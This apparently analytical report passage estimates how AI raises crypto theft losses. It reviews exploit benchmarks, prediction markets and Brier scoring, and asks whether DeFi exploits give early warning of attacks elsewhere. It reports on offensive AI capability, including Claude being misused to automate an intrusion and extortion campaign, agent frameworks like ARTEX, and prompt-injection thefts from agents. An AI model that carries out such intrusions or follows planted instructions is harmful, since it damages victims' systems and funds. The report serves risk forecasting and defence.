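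The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review. They split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Then they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

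For one type of attack, nine security experts made these estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. The researchers also had language models play experts to cover all nine types of attack. A computer then drew random values from each expert's range, multiplied them and repeated this many times to produce a distribution of annual damage.

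In seven of the nine models, current AI raised the expected damage. All four factors contributed, but no single factor was the main cause in every model. Experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more for harder benchmark tasks, where forecasters most need guidance.

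Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the human experts did, and with less uncertainty, so results that rely on them may be too low and too precise. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, so Cybench scores cannot be used to estimate how much more damage a stronger model would enable.

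#### The same method applied to code exploits

This method would suit blockchains, because researchers could check its predictions against the public record. A simplified example shows how the uncertainties would combine. CertiK's figure for the first half of 2026 implies losses from code exploits of about $303 million a year. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that each change over the following year will fall within its invented range below.

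| Factor | Range of change | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1 to 10 times | 63% |
| Chance of success | 1 to 2 times | 6% |
| Average value per theft | 0.2 to 1 times | 31% |

If the three changes are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the central estimate is $606 million, with a 90% range from about $140 million to $2.6 billion. Agent tests mainly provide evidence about the chance of success. Even if they measured that chance exactly, the range would still run from about $150 million to $2.5 billion. Better data on attempts would narrow the forecast much more, but there is less public evidence on attempts than on any other factor.

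### Repair, audits and rescues

Defenders can use the same models to remove flaws before thieves find them. Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers seems to depend on the software. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of seven AI systems in five software environments. None of the flaws had a public description or fix, so the systems are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. The systems had to exploit a flaw in one task and repair it in another, and each task was scored from 0 to 1.

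| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The two tasks have different scoring rules, so the small gap in environment B means little. The repair scores of zero are more informative, because no system earned any credit for a repair in two environments where some attacks succeeded.

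Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, while Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. The older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, a difference that could be due to chance. From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, successful attacks rose by 40 and successful repairs by only 3. This is some evidence that newer models have improved faster at attack than at repair, although GPT-5.3-Codex had much more room to improve at attack.

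A repair may also fail to block other exploits. After defenders had stopped the original exploit, another one worked in 92 of 524 later test periods, or 18%. Some of these periods occurred before the defender had finished, and many were related, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished repairs.

#### Smart contracts are harder to repair

All of this concerns general software, whose maintainers can publish an update. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that, by default, nobody can change a smart contract once it is deployed, and that its owners may be anonymous and offer no way to report a flaw. When Xiao and colleagues tried to report the two flaws from their sweep, the developers of one contract did not reply, and the researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other. Some services can direct their users to new code, but in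 many contracts a flaw has to be repaired before deployment.

Agents are also weaker at writing the repair itself. In Huang and colleagues' CyberChainBench, the best patching score was 23.4%, compared with 43.7% for exploitation and 37.5% for detection. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scores measure different things and agents received hints about the flaw when attempting the exploitation task.

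#### Audits by AI

AI can check a contract cheaply before deployment, but people still have to review many of its findings. Huang, Ji and colleagues write that Code4rena, which runs audit contests, discourages AI-generated reports because so many are invalid. Attackers have less need for human review, since they can run an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and discard it if it fails. Defenders can test suspected flaws the same way, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit shows that a flaw is real. Models that are better at writing exploits can therefore also make audits cheaper.

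Defenders had a head start with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that the programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise may reflect more spending on searches as well as a better model. In the heavily audited software library curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Such a programme does little for abandoned contracts, which have no maintainer to receive reports.

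Developers can instead make automated attacks harder. Huang, Ji and colleagues built a system that spreads a contract's program over several addresses while keeping its source code public. In tests on 387 flawed contracts, three AI agents identified the real flaw in 23.5% of cases without this protection and 6.6% with it. The protection also hinders independent researchers, some of whom would have reported the flaw or rescued the money. An agent better at piecing together several contracts could remove much of the benefit.

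#### Rescues by friendly hackers

When nobody can repair a contract in time, a friendly hacker can take the money through the flaw and return it to its owners. An anonymous outsider did this with the more valuable flaw from the SCONE-bench sweep. A rescue succeeds only if the rescuer acts before every thief, so the chance of success falls as more people search for flaws, unless the number of rescuers grows too. On the ledger, a rescue looks like a theft until the money comes back. To measure how often rescuers win, researchers would have to follow each payment for some time and record who returned it.

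### Losses outside the tests

Even a good forecast of code exploits would be of little use for predicting total crypto theft. Code exploits accounted for a small share of the losses CertiK counted in the first half of 2026. They would have had to grow almost tenfold to double the total.

AI may increase private key compromises, but a test on contract code cannot show by how much. Gervais and Zhou, like Xiao and colleagues, excluded thefts that depend on private keys.

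Other tests cover some of the skills that a key compromise requires. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a complete intrusion on its own. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the test does not assign a dollar value to an intrusion, and it does not include an engineer who might open a malicious file. Calculating expected losses from the result would require the same uncertain estimates of attackers, attempts and damage that Murray and colleagues had to make.

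Contract tests also cannot measure the risk that AI weakens the cryptography protecting private keys. In principle, a thief who could work out private keys would not need a flaw in a contract or an employee's mistake. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency and other government bodies issued a warning about this cryptography on December 2, 2026. Bitcoin fell to its lowest price in 34 months, according to The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026). International Business Times' *Crypto and its Related Stocks Plummet Over AI Cryptography Fears. Bitcoin Plummets* (2026) put the fall at more than 12% and noted that nobody had confirmed a breach.

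Between November 27 and December 6, the crypto market lost about $370 billion in value, 43 times the amount PeckShield counted as stolen in the first ten months of 2026. The warning was probably only one cause. Holders who sold as prices fell lost money, but those losses won't appear in any record of theft or in a forecast based on attempts, successes and the contents of contracts.

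## Forecasts by experts and prediction markets

Traders and expert panels also forecast crypto losses, usually without estimating attempts, success and value separately. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 33 cents corresponds roughly to a 33% probability. The public forecasts for 2026 mostly concern very large thefts and annual totals, which depend little on how well AI agents exploit smart contracts.

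### Another theft above $100 million

Polymarket's *Another crypto hack over $100M by ___?* (2026) opened on April 20, two days after the KelpDAO theft. Traders bet on whether a crypto project or exchange will suffer an exploit or hack worth at least $100 million between the opening and each of three deadlines. The news site Rekt News's ranking of large thefts is the main source for the outcome, but a credible consensus of other reports can also settle it.

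| Deadline | Price on April 25 | Price on May 13 | Theft by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | 42% | 33% | None |
| September 30 | – | 62% | Liquid Network, $320 million |
| December 31 | 86% | 78% | Liquid Network, then Binance |

The April prices come from the tracking site Orrery's *Another crypto hack over $100m by December 31?* (2026) and *Another crypto hack over $100m by June 30?* (2026). According to Hacken's data, no theft over $100 million followed KelpDAO by June 30. Without Drift and KelpDAO, Hacken's second-quarter total for compromised keys and infrastructure falls to about $98 million across 19 incidents, and losses from all code exploits were $87.7 million.

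If large thefts occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). On this assumption, the May prices imply 2.4 to 3 large thefts a year, or slightly more than one between May 13 and the end of October. At least two happened in that period, which is compatible with those prices.

The prices are imprecise because few people traded. By May 13, trading across the whole market totaled $4,662. The three deadlines in the table accounted for $2,264 of that, including only $246 for December. On April 25, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was 33.6 cents for June and 16.1 cents for December, so a single small trade could have moved either price a lot.

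A price can also mislead readers who don't check whether the event has already happened. On April 21, *The Rising Threat of AI in Crypto Security Amid Major Hack Predictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that traders saw a 100% chance of a theft above $100 million by the end of the year and attributed this to Claude Mythos Preview. But that near-certainty reflected the Drift theft, which had happened on April 1. According to the market-data site Struct, an earlier Polymarket question, which covered thefts from November 3, 2025 onwards, was trading at 99.9 cents that month. Traders were much less sure about the new question, which excluded Drift and KelpDAO.

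### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probabilities under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* uses to rank forecasters. For a yes-or-no question, it is

B = (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

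*Another crypto hack over $100m by December 31?* gives a price of 66.5% for an earlier version of the $100 million question, which settled on April 9, eight days after the Drift theft. The score for that price is

(0.665 − 1)² = 0.112

If no theft had occurred, the same price would have scored 0.442. The May prices in the newer question score 0.109 for June, 0.144 for September and 0.048 for December.

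To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so misstating the probability makes the expected score worse. The second term remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability, because the event is uncertain.

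Because of that uncertainty, a few scores are nearly useless for comparing forecasters. Suppose the true chance is 66.5% on every question. A forecaster who always says 66.5% would need about 130 independent questions to score two standard errors better than one who always says 50%. The three deadlines are not even three independent questions, because a large theft in May would have settled all of them.

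### The total for 2026

Polymarket's *Total crypto hack value in 2026?* (2026) also opened on April 20. It resolves based on the sum of the "Amount lost" entries for 2026 incidents in DefiLlama's list of thefts, so it covers gross losses of every type that DefiLlama includes.

| Total above | Late April | May 18 | August 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | – | – | 91% |
| $2 billion | – | – | 47% |
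| $2.5 billion | – | 35% | 17% |
| $3 billion | – | 19% | 9% |
| $3.5 billion | – | – | 5% |
| $4 billion | 26% | 13% | Below 1% |

The earlier prices come from Orrery's pages *Over $3B crypto hack value in 2026?*, *Over $4B crypto hack value in 2026?* and *Over $2.5B crypto hack value in 2026?*, and the May price for $3 billion is also from Orrery. Trading was thin here too. By August 23, people had traded $75,771 across all nine thresholds, but only about a tenth of that was on the six in the table, and $155 was on the $2 billion threshold.

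The Binance theft on October 29 alone exceeded every threshold, so it resolved all the questions that were still open. Even if DefiLlama subtracted the assets that issuers and exchanges froze, the remaining $3.5 billion plus losses from the first half of the year would exceed $4 billion.

The Brier scores for the $4 billion threshold are a poor measure of forecasting skill. The late-April price scores 0.55, the May price 0.76 and a 1% forecast in August 0.98. The scores worsen over the year, although traders had good reason to lower the probability as months passed without a giant theft.

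A rough calculation supports a low probability in August. DefiLlama's total was then below $1.5 billion, so passing $4 billion would take at least another $2.5 billion. Only one theft since January 2020, from Bybit, had reached $1.45 billion, a rate of about 0.15 a year. If the tail exponent is 1, which is consistent with Bundi's DeFi data, a theft of $2.5 billion or more should be 1.7 times rarer than one of $1.45 billion or more. That gives about a 3% chance of one in the last 130 days of the year. A forecaster who gave that probability would have scored 0.94, almost as badly as one who said 1%.

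The outcome is even weaker evidence of how well a forecaster understands AI, because nobody has shown that an AI agent carried out the Binance theft. A forecaster could have predicted every SCONE-bench result correctly and still scored badly, while someone who thought agents were useless would have scored well by expecting another large North Korean attack. The 2025 total had the same weakness, since three thefts accounted for more than two-thirds of the money, according to Chainalysis data reported by Fortune.

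### Expert panels and security firms

In July 2026, Blockaid predicted that AI-related exploits would increase. According to The Block, the company expected "multiple AI agent incidents" in the second half of the year, mostly through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that an agent follows. These would be thefts from AI agents, not by them. Blockaid gave no probability or specific number.

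Blockaid's reasoning implies a rough probability for its prediction. It counted one earlier case, a $216,000 theft from the service Bankr, and estimated that the use of agents was growing about tenfold a year, or 3.2-fold in six months. If incidents grow in proportion and occur independently, the expected number in the second half is about three, and the chance of at least two is about 82%. The prediction is therefore fairly likely to come true, but it will be hard to judge whether it has, because Blockaid called the Bankr theft the first such exploit even though the AIxbt theft came earlier.

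Blockaid also saw "no structural reason" why North Korean attacks that begin with social engineering on LinkedIn would stop. The fake job interviews in the Binance theft broadly fit that expectation.

Security executives gave a more alarming warning on November 18. Diogo Mónica, co-founder of the crypto custodian Anchorage Digital, predicted that AI would make the next twelve months "a slaughterhouse" for crypto security. According to Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), Mónica said that AI tools had gone in three to six months from finding bugs to writing complete exploits and carrying out intrusions on their own. His prediction, like the competing claims of Aráoz and Qureshi, includes no figure that could prove it right or wrong.

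On the same panel, Michael Coates of the Solana Foundation said thieves had taken more than $7.5 billion in 2026, out of $13 billion over the past decade. The decade total looks too low, because his 2026 figure and Chainalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 ($2.2 billion and $3.4 billion) already add up to $13.1 billion. A forecaster who used his figures as a baseline would underestimate how much thieves took in earlier years.

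The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more precise but covers cybercrime in general. Between May 19 and June 10, its panel forecast the losses that victims of cyber-enabled crime report to the FBI. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
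| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 2026 forecasts cannot be scored until the FBI publishes its total for the full year. Even then, scoring them will be difficult because the two scenarios describe progress through 2030, and nobody yet knows which scenario applies. Including the $6.34 billion from Binance in the FBI's total could also make the comparison harder, because that single theft is larger than the $6 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2026.

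The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. No crypto theft so far has come close to $100 billion, and one that did would have to take most of the money in DeFi.

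### Which questions could test the effect of AI

| Question | Public data to settle it | Effect of one very large theft | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total dollars stolen | Yes, from several compilers | Can decide the outcome | Weak |
| Number of code exploits | Yes, from CertiK or Hacken | Adds one at most | Closest to what agent tests measure |
| Median loss | Yes, from CertiK | Almost none | Ambiguous |
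| Losses officially attributed to AI | No regular official count | Depends on what officials say about it | Direct in wording, unreliable in practice |

The number of code exploits is the most useful of these. CertiK counted 204 in the first half of 2026, and a later half-year would need about 284 for the rise to be distinguishable from chance at two standard errors. "Will CertiK report at least 284 code exploits in the first half of 2027?" is therefore a better question than "Will losses exceed $4 billion?" The question would have to specify CertiK's count and the edition of its report, since Hacken counted only 72 code exploits in the first half of 2026. A forecaster could still be right by luck if several thieves copied one attack, or if CertiK's monitoring improved.

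The median is even less sensitive to a single theft. Adding one theft as large as Binance's to CertiK's 344 incidents would move the median by half a place in the ranking by size. But a median can fall for several reasons, so a forecast of it works best alongside a forecast of the number of incidents.

Questions about attribution measure what people say about a theft, which may differ from whether AI was involved. The Metaculus question *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, by dschwarz and will_aldred, asked whether people would attribute such a theft to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 63 forecasters put the chance at 5%, and a copy of the question on another forecasting site resolved No. That outcome gives the 5% forecast a Brier score of 0.0025, but it does not establish that AI played no part in any theft of that size.

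RAND's question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure before July 2026 was more detailed. It listed 19 countries and accepted reports from news organisations, government agencies and cybersecurity firms. Accepting a security firm's report makes such a question easier to settle, but a firm may only suspect that an attacker used AI.

Requiring an official statement to resolve a forecasting question would exclude most speculation, but officials usually attribute a theft to people. *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea within two days of the theft. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) describes a statement that named the TraderTraitor campaign and asked companies to block its addresses. A question on whether North Korea was responsible could have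 been settled that weekend. No comparable official finding exists on how much of the work AI did.

### Errors about capability and errors about losses

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

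Todd's own forecasts were better than most, but they also underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected progress at a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued.

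Epoch AI reached a milder conclusion about forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%, and forecasts for most other benchmarks were reasonably close. The exception was hacking ability, where forecasters underestimated the result on the Cybench test by 20 percentage points.

Todd's results give less reason to expect an equally large error about losses, because forecasters made smaller errors about the economy than about tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Their forecast was too low, but much closer than the forecasts about mathematics. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

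Crypto losses similarly depend on more than the models' ability, including how many thieves use the models and how much money flawed contracts hold. A higher success rate has a limited direct effect on losses. If a forecaster expected agents to exploit 50% of the flawed contracts that thieves try and they exploited all of them, losses would be twice the forecast, provided nothing else changed. The number of attempts has no such limit, so misjudging how much agents lower the cost of each attempt could cause a larger error.

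CertiK's count of code exploits was flat in November 2026, so there is no sign of a large forecasting error so far. Someone who predicted no change because they underestimated the year's newer models would have been right about that month despite the mistake.

The error could still appear later. Todd points out that an increase from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so early growth looks smaller than it is. Losses from code exploits could grow in the same way. CertiK's figures put them at a rate of about $303 million a year. Doubling that once would add less than thieves took from Liquid Network in a single attack, but doubling it three times would bring annual losses to $2.4 billion, about as much as PeckShield counted from all thefts except Binance in the first ten months of 2026.

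## Whether crypto thefts give early warning for other software

Some researchers expect exploitation agents to do measurable harm on blockchains before they do it elsewhere. If they are right, a rise in thefts from smart contracts would be an early warning of similar attacks on hospitals, banks and software companies. The order of events in 2026 fits this claim, since the number of DeFi exploits reached a record in the second quarter and AI-assisted attacks on other organisations rose in the autumn. But agents had already attacked ordinary company networks in 2025, and British officials found that the autumn attacks used known weaknesses, which can be exploited with little of the skill that smart contract tests measure.

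### The claim and what it requires

According to the claim, harm from agents appears first where code is public, payment is immediate and nobody can reverse a transaction. It appears later where an attacker has to find a way in, turn access into money and keep the money. A profit-seeking attacker tries a target when

p × V × k > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value at stake, k is the share of V that the attacker can turn into money and keep, and c is the cost of an attempt.

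In a hypothetical case where every attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a contract that holds $5,000 and lets the thief keep 90% is worth attacking once an attempt costs less than $4.50. A company whose data are worth $20,000, of which an extortionist can collect 10%, is worth attacking only once an attempt costs less than $2. In the first SCONE-bench study, the number of tokens in a successful exploit halved about every four months. If the cost of an attempt fell at that pace, the contract would become worth attacking about four and a half months before the company. Faster progress would shorten that gap.

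The order can also reverse. If the company runs a neglected server and an attack on it has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the attack is profitable at any cost below $20, long before the contract becomes worthwhile. Spies and saboteurs do not need a profit, so the rule does not apply to them.

Crypto thefts would need three properties to work as an early warning.

- They have to lead in time, by long enough for others to act after the compilers have counted and published the thefts.
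- They need a common cause with attacks elsewhere, such as a better model that both kinds of attacker use. Otherwise the order could be a coincidence and might not recur.
- They have to give few false alarms, meaning that they seldom rise without a rise elsewhere afterwards.

Records also occur by chance. If the number of DeFi exploits per quarter had followed the same distribution since the start of 2020, the chance of at least one record quarter in 2026 would be 4 in 28, or 14%. A forecaster who treated every record as a warning would raise a false alarm in about one year in seven, and more often if DeFi were growing.

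### Arguments for an early warning

Xiao and colleagues argue that attacks on other software require many of the same skills as attacks on smart contracts. An agent has to read unfamiliar code, notice where its behavior differs from what its developers intended, and write a program that exploits the difference. If one improvement in models raises all of these abilities, both contracts and other software should become easier to attack.

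Crypto thefts are also visible sooner, since a theft from a contract appears on the ledger within minutes, while a company may take weeks to notice an intrusion. On September 22, 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Martin still reported no matching rise in exploitation in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to September. These statements may be compatible, since Martin's concerned newly found flaws and the NCSC's concerned old weaknesses. But if officials needed two months to recognise the rise, crypto data could be useful even if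 attacks on crypto don't increase before attacks on other software.

Attackers also seem to have turned to neglected targets in both areas. CertiK found that monthly exploits of contracts at least a year old more than tripled in the first half of 2026. The NCSC warned that attackers can now take just minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Easier searching would explain both observations. In the earlier formula for expected loss, it raises the number of attempts more than the chance that each succeeds.

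### Arguments against

Smart contracts are unusual programs. Most are short, many are written in the same few languages, and an agent that finds a flaw can often take the money in one transaction. A web browser has millions of lines of code and several layers of defence, so an attacker who exploits one flaw may still be confined to a small part of the program. Skill at trading tokens through a flawed contract does not help an attacker get past the remaining defences.

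Dollar losses would also give many false alarms. Code exploits made up only 12% of the losses CertiK counted by value in the first half of 2026, and North Korean thefts dominate the largest losses. A forecaster watching dollar losses would have raised the alarm after the Ronin theft in 2022 and the Bybit theft in 2025, although neither was evidence of better AI.

Falling token prices can hide a rise in thefts. Between November 27 and December 6, 2026, the value of all cryptocurrencies fell by 18%, so the same thefts of the same tokens would have produced about 18% less in recorded losses, while the FBI was warning of more attacks elsewhere. Counting code exploits instead of dollars avoids the problems with prices and stolen keys, but the count is small. To be distinguishable from chance, CertiK's half-year count would have to rise by about 21% if thefts were independent, and by about 39%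 if they cluster as much as those in Bundi's data.

Attackers can also move between targets. If AI agents made extortion more profitable than theft from smart contracts, some criminals would leave crypto, and thefts there could fall while attacks on companies rose. This makes crypto thefts hard to use as an early warning without knowing where attackers expect to earn the most.

### The order of events

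The main evidence for a rise outside crypto comes from three governments.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes a November 24 statement in which NCSC officials said attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a language model through the steps of an intrusion. Developers made these programs to test an organisation's defences with its permission. The officials did not say how many incidents there had been.

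The clearest figures come from Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access in each month from April to June, more than 200 in July, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October, compared with an average of 3.4 a day in the previous fiscal year.

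Part of that jump may come from a few attacks that each affected many companies. Nippon.com notes that one attack on a cloud provider can lead to breaches at several of its customers, and that such cases are becoming common. The figures also exclude financial and telecommunications firms, and the commission did not determine how many of the attacks involved AI. Even so, a fivefold rise within a month is much larger than any recent change in the number of code exploits.

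The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The notice uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, a usage that Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) traces to an executive order. Skinner adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. But the FBI gave no count of incidents, and according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

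| Date | Smart contracts and DeFi | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | – | Anthropic reports an extortion campaign that an attacker automated with Claude |
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5, which solves 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench | – |
| April to June 2026 | Record number of DeFi exploits | Record patching begins to draw official attention |
| July | – | Breach reports in Japan pass 200 a month |
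| September | – | Start of the "marked rise" reported by the NCSC |
| October | – | 830 reports in Japan in 16 days; start of the campaigns in the FBI's December notice |

Crypto led other software by about one month (June to July) to six months (April to October), depending on which events a researcher compares. A lead is easy to find if the researcher chooses the events after seeing the data. It is also uncertain when crypto incidents began to rise, because CertiK's count of all incidents was flat between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, and the second-quarter rise in Hacken's count of code exploits was within the range expected by chance.

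The first documented attacks using AI hit other systems before DeFi. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, collects several cases from that summer. In the campaign that Anthropic disrupted, Claude explored and entered networks, collected passwords, chose which data to steal, worked out how much to demand and wrote the extortion messages. In July, Ukrainian officials found Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands during an attack. These cases predate the DeFi record by more than half a year, and by mid-2026 Hacken still knew of no code exploit that forensic evidence tied to AI.

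That comparison is not decisive either, because companies that run AI models can see an attack in their own account records, while a blockchain shows only the transactions. Agents could have stolen from contracts in 2025 without anyone recognising it. The record therefore rules out the strong claim that documented agent attacks begin on blockchains, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that large increases in their number begin there.

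#### A rival explanation for the autumn

NCSC officials named ARTEX as the predominant framework at the time. In an alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says ARTEX has been misused since at least August 2026 and describes it as free, open-source software that lets people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ThreatRoundup says the program was released in July.

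ARTEX came out after the DeFi record, so it cannot have caused both rises. Its release could explain the timing of the autumn attacks without any link to crypto. The two rises could still share an earlier cause, since ARTEX needs a capable language model to direct, and the NCSC also blamed cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The same cheap models could have helped thieves search old contracts in the spring, but nobody has shown that they did.

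The officials also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Some of these groups use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and used a weakness after 90 minutes. If older models are enough for such attacks, the newest models' progress on smart contracts did not make those attacks possible.

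Recorded attacks may have risen partly because organisations notice agents where they would have missed a patient human intruder. The NCSC considers the frameworks easy to detect because they try many things quickly and generate a lot of traffic. Easier detection would not explain the harm to victims, however.

#### How much one sequence can establish

A rise in AI-enabled attacks on other software looked likely even without the evidence from crypto thefts. In an earlier assessment of the AI threat to 2027, the NCSC judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months.

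Suppose a forecaster thought a rise in the second half of 2026 was 80% likely if crypto thefts gave no early warning, and certain if they did. Seeing the rise would multiply the odds on the early-warning claim by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a forecaster who began at 50% should move to about 56%. If the forecaster had thought the rise only 30% likely without early warning, the same observation would raise belief in the claim from 50% to 77%. The sequence is therefore much more persuasive to someone who had not expected the autumn attacks.

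A better test would ask whether past crypto thefts improve a forecast that already uses past attacks elsewhere:

Yₜ = a + bYₜ₋₁ + cXₜ₋ₖ + error

Here Y is the number of attacks outside crypto in month t, X is the number of code exploits k months earlier, and a, b and c are numbers to estimate. If crypto adds useful warning, c should be positive, and including X should improve forecasts for months not used to fit the equation. The researcher should also run the test in reverse, using attacks elsewhere to predict code exploits. Japan's commission first released preliminary statistics of this kind in 2026, but they cover only six and a half months, which is too short to estimate the relation, let alone count false alarms.

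Code exploits also did not keep rising with the other attacks, since CertiK's count was flat in November. A leading indicator can level off before the thing it predicts, so this does not refute the claim. It would be evidence against the expectation that continuing improvement in models would push up both numbers.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Controlled tests avoid some of these difficulties because researchers know which model they are running. If smart contract exploits give early warning of exploits in other software, models should become good at attacking contracts first. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this on browsers, operating systems and other common programs.

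Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google Chrome and many other applications. An AI agent receives a flawed version and the repair, so it does not have to find the flaw. It must develop an exploit, and software checks how far it gets through 16 steps. An agent that reaches the highest level can run any code it chooses within the engine's process.

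Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 got any further. Claude Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws across the benchmark's two standard set-ups. No other model reached that level in those set-ups, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

ExploitGym, led by researchers from four universities and institutes, is broader. It includes 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and many open-source projects. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to gain unauthorised control. In the main comparison, with certain defences turned off, Mythos Preview succeeded through the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15 (2%). Also counting successes through other flaws, the totals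 were 226 and 36.

#### Whether skill on contracts came first

Opus 4.5 solved 65% of recent contracts in SCONE-bench. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, succeeded on only 2% of ExploitGym's flaws with defences off. The large jump on browsers and kernels came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On this measure, skill on contracts led by about five months, which is the best evidence for the claim that crypto thefts give early warning for other software.

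The size of the lead depends on where each test sets its threshold. SCONE-bench gives an agent eight attempts and requires a small profit, while ExploitBench's top level requires control that many professional researchers would struggle to obtain. If ExploitBench had counted triggering a flaw as success, earlier models would have passed, and the lead would have shrunk or disappeared. Models would also have succeeded on contracts later if the test had included only difficult ones.

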